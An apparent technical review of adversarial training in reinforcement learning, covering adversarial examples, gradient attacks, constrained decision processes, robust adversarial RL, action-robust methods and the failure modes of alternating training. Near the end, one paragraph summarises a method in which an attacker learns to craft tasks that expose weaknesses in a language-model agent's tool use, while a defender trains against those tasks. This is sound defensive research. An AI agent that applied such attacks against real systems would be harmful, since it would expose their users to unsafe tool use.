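# Adversarial training in reinforcement learning: safety constraints and perturbations linked over time

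## Adversarial training for single inputs, and what changes when decisions form a sequence

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning system to withstand small disturbances. During training, an adversary, usually simulated, searches for the disturbances that do the most damage, and the system trains on those. The method comes from image classification, where each input is handled separately. Researchers later applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

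*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) criticises most adversarial training methods for letting the adversary pick each disturbance without regard to the one before, although real wind seldom reverses from one instant to the next. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism and adds that most methods protect only the reward, the score that the agent learns to maximise, and ignore separate limits on unsafe behaviour. A car trained this way may keep up a good score under attack and still leave its lane too often. *TCRL* does cite earlier methods that address safety by training agents against an attacker aimed at safety cost.

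### Adversarial examples and training on them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the name "adversarial example" to an input altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet enough that a classifier gets it wrong. They took an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ output that label:

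$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss on label $l$ (the loss is the number that training minimises), and adjusted the weight until the label flipped. This worked for every network and sample they tried. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable to a person, but the classifier was still right 51% of the time. Purpose-built changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified examples built for one network, though the error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair.

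The same paper describes an early form of adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continuously replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. A small network trained this way had an error below 1.2% on ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for one trained with a standard penalty on large weights. They reported a gain in accuracy on clean images, and generating each adversarial example required a separate, slow optimisation.

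Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, removed the cost. Their argument starts from a linear model that multiplies the input by a weight vector $w$. If an adversary may change each of $n$ inputs by at most $\varepsilon$, the most effective choice is to push every input in the direction of the sign of its weight. The output then moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is now the average size of a weight. No single input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, but the effect grows with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands. Neural networks, they argued, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

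$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $y$ is the correct label and $J$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction of change in each pixel that raises the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the size, and $\varepsilon$ sets how far every pixel moves. This method, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one backward pass through the network.

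Because the attack takes little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could build new adversarial examples throughout training. They gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss, and error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same maximum size, and error under attack stayed at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Random changes point in all directions and mostly cancel, so they seldom produce a hard example. The 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, so it may not hold for other attacks.

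How much care became clear in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They found that networks trained on one-step examples with a large $\varepsilon$ learn to cope with that narrow set of examples and show no resistance to a stronger attack. Their remedy was to write down the goal before choosing any attack:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

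In the min-max objective, the adversary picks the change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ that makes the loss $L$ largest for one image. The expectation averages this worst loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average small. Nearly all later adversarial training methods in reinforcement learning are variations on this objective.

To approximate the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues repeated the gradient step, an attack known as projected gradient descent:

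$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big).$$

Each round moves the image a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The operator $\Pi$ then moves the result to the nearest point inside the allowed set. The counter $k$ numbers rounds of computation on a single image, not steps in time. Training then takes an ordinary gradient step on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in practice.

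On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. A network trained only on clean digits fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the one-step attack. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the strongest attack. These figures date from 2017 and are mainly of historical interest, but the method's logical limitation still applies. A small worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed change fools the network on those inputs, but a gradient attack may not find the worst allowed change. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found no outliers with much higher loss, which is good evidence but not proof that none exist.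 Methods for reinforcement learning have the same limitation, and the worst change is harder to find there.

### Decision problems with and without a cost limit

The standard model of a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value is the total reward it can expect from a given start:

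$$V_r^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The factor $\gamma^t$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead carries about 37% of the weight of a reward now. Most algorithms never compute this sum directly. They use the Bellman equation, which, as the survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, splits the value of a state into the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state follows:

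$$V_r^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V_r^\pi(s')\big].$$

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, which registers unsafe events, and a cost limit $d$. The cost has its own value function $V_c^\pi$, defined like the one above with $c$ in place of $r$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi(s)\le d .$$

The Lagrangian method, a common way to solve a problem with a cost limit, turns the limit into a penalty on each unit of cost and adjusts the size of that penalty during training.

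One example is a car that has to keep to its lane. It comes from *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and that proposes a training method called RADAR. The task is a good illustration regardless of the method's merits. The state consists of the car's sideways distance from the lane centre, its heading error and its speed. The action is a steering angle. An episode lasts 200 steps of 0.05 seconds, or ten seconds in all. The reward at each step is minus the square of the distance from the centre, and the cost is 1 for every step in which the car is more than 1.5 metres from the centre. The cost limit is 10.

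Reward and cost are clearly related here, but they can rank two policies in opposite order. A car that drives the whole episode 1.4 metres off centre collects a reward of −392 and no cost. Another car stays in the middle for 180 steps and spends the other 20 at 1.6 metres off centre. If we ignore the time it takes to drift there, its reward is about −51, which is far better, but its cost is 20, twice the limit.

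The definition is also weaker than the word "limit" suggests, because it bounds only the expected cost. A policy that stays in its lane for nineteen episodes out of twenty and spends the whole of the twentieth outside it has an average cost of exactly 10 and passes. Discounting weakens the constraint further. With $\gamma=0.99$, a car that leaves its lane after step 150 and never returns has a discounted cost of about 8.7, although it spent 50 steps outside. A paper's safety claims therefore mean different things depending on whether it reports discounted cost or a plain count of unsafe steps.

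### What a sequence changes

When a classifier misreads one image, the error doesn't affect the next image. In a decision process, an error changes the state from which the next decision is made. Suppose a car travels at 25 metres per second, steers by its heading alone, and has a heading sensor that is off by 0.02 radians (just over one degree). The car drifts sideways by 2.5 centimetres per step, which is harmless in a single step but takes it to the edge of the lane after 60. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a car plans its route from a slightly false GPS position and drives into a wall. The adversary in the paper's model changes only the reading, but the policy acts on that reading, and its action changes the true state.

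A policy also differs from a classifier in having no correct label for each input. Nobody supplies the right steering angle for each state, so the agent has to work out which angles are good from rewards that may arrive much later. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to attack trained policies with adversarial examples at test time. They replaced $y$ in the gradient formula with the policy's own preferred action, assuming that a well-trained policy usually prefers the best one. An agent trained with deep Q-networks estimates the long-run reward of each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. This hard choice has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so for these agents they first had to convert the estimates into probabilities.

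With this substitute, changes of 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 often cut the agent's score by half or more, across four Atari games and three training algorithms. But an attack of this kind aims to change the agent's preferred action, which does not always cause much harm. A slightly different steering angle matters very little in the middle of an empty lane but may cause a crash near the edge. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reports an experiment on the game Pong in which an attacker exploited this difference by using the agent's value function to decide when to interfere. This was more efficient than altering every frame.

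So the measure of harm has to be the whole episode. Huang and colleagues already reported their results as the total reward averaged over ten complete games, even though their attack computed each perturbation from a single moment. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) builds the idea into the definition of the opponent: the optimal adversary for a policy is the one under which the policy earns its lowest expected discounted reward from every state. The counterpart of the min-max objective is then

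$$\max_\pi\,\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\nu$ is the adversary's whole strategy, a rule for choosing a perturbation in every situation. In the version for images, the inner maximum sits inside the expectation, and the adversary solves a separate problem for each picture. Here the expectation sits inside the minimum, since the adversary's choices help to decide which states come up at all. An adversary that minimised only the next reward could miss a perturbation that looks harmless now and is ruinous twenty steps later.

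A further difficulty is that an agent gathers its own training data, whereas a classifier learns from a fixed collection of examples. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network, identified two consequences of this, that successive states closely resemble one another and that the distribution of states shifts as the agent learns new behaviour. An adversary in the training loop adds a second source of change, because the perturbations that hurt the policy change as it improves. The new perturbations send the car to other parts of the road, which the policy then has to learn about.

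Early attempts to apply the image method to reinforcement learning gave poor results, although these differences do not prove that it must fail. Zhang and colleagues found that, in most of the environments they considered, simply generating attacked states during training and feeding them to a standard algorithm either made learning unstable and the agent worse, or added little robustness against strong attacks. They cite an attempt by Behzadan and Munir on Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21. Adversarial training raised the agent's score under attack from −21 to −5, so it still clearly lost.

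### Where a perturbation enters, and how large it may be

An adversary can interfere at three places in the loop between agent and environment. Here $p_t$ is the perturbation at time step $t$, and a tilde marks a quantity that the adversary has altered.

| Place | What the adversary changes | In symbols | The lane-keeping car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the policy receives as input | $\tilde s_t=s_t+p_t$ | The position sensor reads 20 cm too far left |
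| Action | The command on its way to the environment | $\tilde a_t=a_t+p_t$ | The wheels turn 0.1 radians further than commanded |
| Dynamics | How the system responds to the command | $\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)$ in place of $P(s'\mid s,a)$ | A crosswind, a heavier load, a slippery road |

Wu and colleagues classify attacks similarly and add the reward signal as a target. Tampering with the reward corrupts learning but has no direct effect on a finished policy, which no longer uses the reward to choose its actions.

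The distinction matters because the agent has different information in each case. When the adversary changes the dynamics, the car ends up somewhere else, but the policy receives the car's true new position and can correct. When the adversary changes the observation, the environment still responds to the true state while the policy responds to a false one, and the evidence that something is wrong comes through the same corrupted sensor. Zhang and colleagues stress that changing observations differs from what the older theory of robust decision processes covers, which is changes to the system such as a different mass or length.

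Perturbed actions lie between the two, and authors classify them differently. In the lane-keeping task, the adversary adds up to 0.1 radians to the commanded steering angle, and the RADAR preprint calls this a dynamics attack. That label is reasonable, because if every command $a$ becomes $a+p$ before it reaches the wheels, the policy faces a system that responds to $a$ as the old one responded to $a+p$. But papers are harder to compare when some classify the same kind of perturbation as "dynamics" and others as "action".

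An adversary with no restrictions makes the problem trivial, as it can replace every reading with nonsense. The usual restriction is a per-step budget $\varepsilon$, the largest perturbation allowed at any one time step. In the definition of Liang and colleagues, an adversary that perturbs observations must satisfy

$$\|s_t-\tilde s_t\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{at every step } t,$$

and one that perturbs actions must satisfy the same condition with $a$ in place of $s$. The double bars stand for some measure of size, and the choice is not innocent. Under the maximum norm, $\varepsilon$ caps the change to each single number in the observation. Under the Euclidean norm it caps the overall length of the change. Huang and colleagues also tried a norm that caps the sum of the changes, which let the adversary alter a few pixels a great deal; with budgets matched across the norms, this did the most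 damage to their Atari agents. Zhang and colleagues allow for something more general, a set $B(s)$ of readings that the adversary may substitute when the true state is $s$, and suggest that it reflect the task, for instance the known error of a sensor.

The word "budget" is slightly misleading, because the full $\varepsilon$ is available again at each step, whatever the adversary did before. In the lane-keeping episode, the adversary may turn the wheels by an extra 0.1 radians at each of the 200 steps.

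### What "independent across time steps" refers to

Many papers describe such perturbations as temporally independent. In most of this literature, this means that the set of perturbations the adversary may choose from does not depend on the past. At step $t$ it may pick any $p_t$ with $\|p_t\|\le\varepsilon$, whatever $p_{t-1}$ was. The perturbations it picks need not be statistically independent, as random noise drawn afresh at each step would be.

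The formal model of Zhang and colleagues shows how much the two meanings differ. Their adversary is a deterministic function of the current state, so the same state always produces the same perturbation. They also prove that, for a given policy, the adversary would gain nothing by randomising. Since a car's state changes little in a twentieth of a second, such an adversary may well produce nearly the same perturbation many times in a row. For example, a sensor that reads 20 centimetres too far left throughout the episode fits the model.

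The RADAR preprint, for example, uses the word in its statistical sense, defining an attack as time-correlated when the probability of the next perturbation depends on earlier ones. This describes the adversary's behaviour. Liang and colleagues use the word to describe the set of allowed perturbations, which they say is usually assumed to stay the same from one step to the next. "Uncoupled" is the safer word for perturbations restricted only by a per-step budget. Liang and colleagues give the example of an adversary that can blow the wind hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next, and they suspect that preparing for such reversals makes a policy needlessly cautious. An uncoupled budget permits these reversals but does not require them, since a wind that blows southeast at full strength for the whole episode also satisfies it.

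## Training against an opponent that disturbs the system, 2005 to 2026

Before reinforcement learning took up the idea, engineers in robust control already treated wind and other disturbances as the moves of an opponent. Robust control is the design of controllers for systems that nobody can model exactly, and its H∞ ("H-infinity") approach looks for the controller that does best against the most harmful disturbance. The simplest case is a linear system in which every quantity is a single number. The state $x_t$ might be a car's distance from the lane centre, $u_t$ the controller's command and $w_t$ the disturbance:

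$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t .$$

The controller tries to make the following sum small, and the disturbance tries to make it large:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(Qx_t^2+R_u u_t^2-R_w w_t^2\big).$$

The first term penalizes the controller for being off target and the second for effort. The third has a minus sign because it penalizes the opponent for the force it uses. The disturbance has no limit at any single step, so the weight $R_w$ restrains it in place of the per-step budget $\varepsilon$ used in adversarial training. Control engineers call this sum the "cost". It is the negative of a reward and is unrelated to the cost signal that counts unsafe events.

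Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought the game against a disturbing opponent into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2005). In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues describe that method as an actor, a disturber and a critic that learn without a model of the system. They added deep neural networks for both players, because nobody can solve the game analytically for most nonlinear systems.

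### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

Pinto and colleagues wanted policies trained in a simulator to work on real robots, whose masses and friction always differ somewhat from the simulated ones. They could not list every possible difference, so they treated each as an extra force. For example, a floor with more friction acts like a force at the robot's foot that opposes its motion. They hypothesized that a policy able to withstand any force an adversary might apply would also withstand these differences.

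They tested it on five simulated machines. The adversary pushes the foot of Hopper, a one-legged robot, in two dimensions. It pushes both feet on Walker2d, both feet and the torso on HalfCheetah, and the centre of the pole on an inverted pendulum. They choose these points and the maximum force, so they can aim the adversary at known weak spots.

At every step, the agent (called the protagonist) and the adversary observe the state and act at the same time. The protagonist receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. This is the max-min objective given earlier, with forces as the perturbations.

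The time needed to solve such a game exactly grows exponentially with the number of actions, so Pinto and colleagues alternated between training the two players. They trained the protagonist against a frozen adversary for a number of rounds, then trained the adversary against a frozen protagonist, and repeated the cycle. A frozen opponent is part of the environment, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can handle each phase. They used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far a single update can change the policy.

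For each task, they trained 50 policies from different starting points, with and without an adversary. In tests without disturbances, the best adversarially trained policy outscored the best ordinary one on HalfCheetah (5,444 to 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 to 5,418). The ordinary policy scored slightly higher on Hopper (3,614 to 3,590) and Swimmer (358 to 354), and both scored 1,000 on the pendulum. Their claim that adversarial training helps even without disturbances therefore rests on the average over all 50 runs, which was higher with an adversary on the four harder tasks.

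The tests under changed physics are more informative because the protagonist had not experienced those conditions in training. Pinto and colleagues trained Hopper and Walker2d with a torso mass of 3.53 and HalfCheetah with 6.36, then varied the mass in one test and friction in another. As friction moved away from its training value, ordinary policies lost much of their reward, while adversarially trained ones lost less. When mass and friction changed together, the adversarially trained policies earned more reward for most combinations on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Pinto and colleagues published these results as curves and heat maps without a table of scores, so the exact gain is hard to determine.

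The adversary also learned to plan ahead. When the pendulum's cart is moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of motion. The cart must then go even faster to keep the pole up, and may run out of track. Pushing the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

This method has no cost limit, so a fall matters only through the lost reward. The forces allowed at each step also don't depend on earlier forces, so the adversary may push a foot forwards with full force at one step and backwards with full force at the next.

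### Perturbing the agent's actions

The method of Pinto and colleagues needs a simulator that accepts outside forces, and someone has to choose where those forces act. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) avoids both requirements by letting the adversary interfere with the agent's actions. A single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's strength.

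In their probabilistic model, the adversary replaces the action altogether with probability $\alpha$:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the adversary's policy. In their noisy model, the two always act together, and the system carries out $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$. With $\alpha=0.1$, an adversary of the first kind would seize the wheel of the lane-keeping car in about 20 of the 200 steps. Under the noisy model, the wheels would receive nine tenths of the policy's command and one tenth of the adversary's at every step. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic model to a sudden push and the noisy one to a robot that is heavier than expected.

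In the probabilistic model, only one player controls any given step, and Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent always has a best policy that needs no randomness. In the noisy model, the agent may have to randomise. Suppose that commands lie between −1 and 1, the reward is the square of the executed command, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so that the executed command is the average of the agent's and the adversary's. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is zero. The adversary can cancel any other fixed command in the same way. An agent that picks 1 or −1 by tossing a coin earns at least 0.25 on average, because the adversary doesn't know which command to cancel.

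They also prove that an alternating procedure converges to the equilibrium for the probabilistic model if every step is exact. Neural networks don't meet that condition, and the authors call their practical version a heuristic. It trains an actor, an adversary and a critic by gradient steps, with ten actor updates for each adversary update in the probabilistic model. In most of the simulated robot tasks, both models beat ordinary training when the authors changed the robot's mass or replaced some actions with random ones. They often did better without these changes too. Random actions are a mild test, since an adversary would choose much worse ones. On the inverted pendulum, the probabilistic model did worse than ordinary training. The authors suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not have suited the task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole.

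Another experiment suggests that the adversary's strength matters generally. In theory, it should make no difference in the probabilistic model which player optimises fully against the other. But performance fell when Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary more updates than the actor. The total number of steps was the same, so the actor also had less training, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a stronger adversary from that of a less trained actor.

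Neither model has a cost limit, and in both, the adversary's influence at one step doesn't depend on what it did at the step before. The probabilistic model corresponds to a rectangular uncertainty set, where the worst case can be chosen separately for each state.

### Why alternating training can fail

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that freezing one player while the other improves easily makes the system unstable. They tested this on the linear game from the start of this section, where they could compute every gradient exactly.

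At the equilibrium of this game, each player responds in proportion to the state, with $u_t=-Kx_t$ and $w_t=-Lx_t$. Each step then multiplies the state by $A-BK-CL$, and the system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The paper's example uses $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$, and starts with $K=-4.6$ and no disturbance ($L=0$). The factor is then 0.63, so any deviation shrinks by more than a third at each step, and the policy looks reasonable.

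If the adversary improves while $K$ stays fixed, the factor becomes $0.63+0.15L$, which passes 1 when $L$ reaches about 2.47. The adversary's gain from a larger deviation always exceeds the penalty for the extra force, so its problem has no finite solution and the state grows without limit. A policy that is stable without an adversary can therefore still be a bad starting point for training.

Starting from a better value, $K=-6.6$, doesn't remove the problem. The adversary does have a best reply, $L=-2.56$, and the system remains stable against it. But when that reply is held fixed and $K$ is improved, the protagonist itself makes the system unstable. At every step, the fixed adversary's force subtracts about $13.6\,x_t^2$ from the total that the protagonist wants to minimise, while the protagonist's own term adds $(1+K^2)\,x_t^2$. Once $K$ is closer to zero than about −3.5, more is subtracted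 than added, so the protagonist lowers its total by letting the deviation grow. It has learned to exploit the adversary's fixed behaviour, which the adversary would never keep up if it could respond.

Zhang, Hu and Başar's remedy is to start with a policy that can already withstand the worst disturbance, then train the adversary to completion after each small step of the protagonist. They prove that the system then stays stable throughout training and that the policy converges to the equilibrium, and they offer a way to find such a starting policy. The proof covers only linear systems with a good starting policy, whereas a neural network with random initial weights usually can't withstand much disturbance. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Tessler and colleagues, whose agents did worse with a better-trained adversary.

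### Restraining the adversary, or training several

Several later methods try to stop the adversary from becoming too strong for the agent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) starts from the observation that, when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. Such an adversary biases the data that the agent learns from and may even leave the policy less robust than before. The method imposes a dissipation inequality, a condition from control theory that prevents a system from building up more energy than the disturbance puts in. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, say that it guarantees stability. They also describe methods that raise the adversary's strength gradually, or that make it choose less rationally early in training. These methods constrain how the system or the training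 behaves and don't limit the number of unsafe events.

*Taming the Adversary* (2026) restrains the adversary through its objective, the ratio of accumulated control cost to accumulated squared disturbance. A hard push helps the adversary only if it raises the control cost proportionately. Unlike a per-step budget, this objective still counts force used early in the episode at the end. But it doesn't link successive perturbations. A push of 1 followed by a push of −1 adds the same amount to the squared total as two pushes of 1, so the disturbance term doesn't penalize reversing direction.

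A second problem is overfitting to a single opponent. Pinto and colleagues trained their adversary because they expected a protagonist to overfit to a fixed one, but their protagonist still faces only one adversary at a time. Vinitsky and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, replaced the single adversary with a group. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) argues that averaging over the whole group may reduce robustness, since weak adversaries dilute the effect of the strong ones. Its method keeps a group but updates only the few adversaries that currently do the most harm. The resulting policies outperformed those from the population method when each faced new adversaries trained specifically against it.

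In one of its control experiments, a variant that updated every adversary in the group performed poorly even against the worst member of its own group, which it had met in training. Having many opponents is therefore not enough. Policy-space response oracles, a family of methods that adds new opponents to a growing pool, also depend on how the pool is used. A group of adversaries makes the attacks more varied, but the perturbations allowed at each step depend on earlier ones only if each adversary has a memory.

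### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do away with the trained adversary, which needs extra samples and computation. They put the worst perturbation directly into the Bellman equation:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\Big].$$

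$Q_{\text{adv}}$ is the long-run reward of action $a$ if an adversary perturbs every later action as harmfully as it can. Nie and colleagues prove that applying this rule repeatedly converges to the policy's true worst-case value. With neural networks, they must search for $\delta$ by projected gradient descent, which may miss the worst perturbation, as it may for images. They also train an ordinary critic, and the policy improves a weighted mix of the two. If the two critics' gradients conflict, one version of the method removes the conflicting part of each.

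Under the strongest attack they tried, their method scored 2,575 on Hopper, compared with 1,852 for the best alternative built on the same algorithm. On Walker2d it scored 1,936 against 1,415, but this difference is much less certain because the standard errors were 381 and 356. On HalfCheetah without any attack, the new method scored 12,088 and ordinary training 9,745, while the better of Tessler and colleagues' two action-robust models scored only 1,461 in this reimplementation. Under the strongest attack on Hopper and Walker2d, the new method and action-robust training had similar scores, so the new method's main advantage over training against an adversary was that its policy still performed well without an attack.

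Nie and colleagues call their perturbations "temporally correlated" because the minimum depends on later steps. But the only limit on the perturbations is a budget at each step, so the perturbation at one step doesn't restrict those at other steps. The method protects only reward.

*UACER* keeps the trained adversary and tries to steady the learning. Its authors argue that a changing adversary makes the critic's estimates swing, so that the policy chases a moving target. They give each player $K$ critics and combine their estimates:

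$$Q_E=\mu_Q+\beta(n)\,\sigma_Q .$$

Here $\mu_Q$ is the average of the critics' value estimates and $\sigma_Q$ measures how much those estimates differ. The weight $\beta(n)$ falls from 1 towards zero over training, so the protagonist first favours actions whose value is uncertain and later relies on the average.

*UACER* froze each final policy and trained a new adversary against it, a more demanding test than the adversary from training. Its method scored highest on all four tasks. On Hopper-Hop it scored 97, and the best alternative scored 15. On Cheetah-Run the scores were 313 and 293, a difference well within the spread of the five runs. *UACER* also measured stability as the average percentage drop in performance between successive evaluations. Its method's average drop was 1.7% on Walker-Run, the lowest of six methods, but 7.7% on Cheetah-Run, where four of the other five had smaller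 drops, including Pinto and colleagues' method at 6.9%.

The theorem in *UACER* assumes that each critic is correct on average, which may not hold when the opponent keeps changing. The proof also treats the error of the critics' average as zero, although some random error remains with a finite number of critics. The experiments are stronger evidence for the method than the theorem. *UACER* has no cost limit, and it caps the adversary's force at each step regardless of the force at the previous step.

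Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, address a different defect. A trained adversary, or a finite set of simulators, covers only some of the ways in which a system might respond, and the worst may lie between them. They instead allow any transition rule $p$ whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training rule $\hat p$, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, is at most $\epsilon$. The worst case over this infinite set reduces to a search for one number, $\eta$:

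$$\inf_{p}\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\sup_{\eta\ge 0}\Big\{-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\Big\}.$$

The exponential gives more weight to next states with low value. Suppose a step is equally likely to lead to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. With a budget of $\epsilon=0.1$, the adversary can raise the chance of the bad state from 50% to about 72%, which cuts the expected value from 5 to about 2.8. It would need a budget of about 0.69 to make the bad state certain. The method therefore prepares the policy for limited bad luck without the extreme caution that comes from always assuming the worst outcome.

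A small network predicts $\eta$ for each state and action. Separately, the method trains on simulators with different physical parameters and gives more weight to those where the current policy does badly, within a second divergence budget. Without either part, performance on Walker2d dropped faster once the parameters left the training range.

Their harder test was a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a flexible cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The unfamiliar setting doubled both limits and the random forces. The comparison includes proximal policy optimisation (a standard algorithm), both alone and with randomly varied simulators, and EPOpt, which trains on the simulators where the policy does worst.

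| Method | Tracking error, familiar setting (cm) | Tracking error, unfamiliar setting (cm) | Crashes, unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| With varied simulators | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Pinto and colleagues' method | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The errors count only flights that didn't crash, which makes methods that crashed often look better than they should. The crash rates are reportedly based on 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 aren't whole numbers. If 20 is right, having no crashes is still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%.

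The crash column is the closest any of these methods comes to a measure of safety, but Kim and Sreenath only count crashes afterwards and set no limit on them during training. Their uncertainty set is rectangular, so in principle the worst response can change abruptly from one step to the next. In the tests, the load and cable stayed constant throughout each flight, though random forces acted at every step. A policy trained for uncoupled changes coped well with a constant one in this case. The comparison didn't include a policy trained for coupled changes, so it is unknown whether one would have done better.

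Researchers now use the same two-player training for language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with external tools. In *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an attacker learns to construct tasks that expose weaknesses in a defender's use of tools, while the defender learns to complete tasks safely under those attacks. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that the defender became more robust to attack and kept its general abilities, based on benchmarks of agent safety and general ability.

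## Training against false observations, 2017 to 2025

Other adversaries falsify what the agent observes instead of pushing the system or altering the agent's commands. Huang and colleagues first attacked trained policies this way, and found that the adversary doesn't need access to the policy it attacks. In most of the Atari games they tested, perturbations computed on one policy significantly lowered the score of another trained for the same game, though by less than perturbations computed on the target policy itself. In Pong, an adversary allowed to change a few pixels by a large amount drew a fake ball below the real one. Huang and colleagues suggested adding perturbed examples to training as a future defence.

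The early defences attacked the agent's observations at some or all training steps, with poor results. Zhang and colleagues tested such defences against stronger attacks. Attacking half the training frames of a deep Q-network lowered its Pong score from 21 to 10.1 when tested without an attack, and a ten-step gradient attack still reduced the score to −21, the lowest possible. On the simulated robot Hopper, a policy attacked at half of its training steps scored 174 when tested without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

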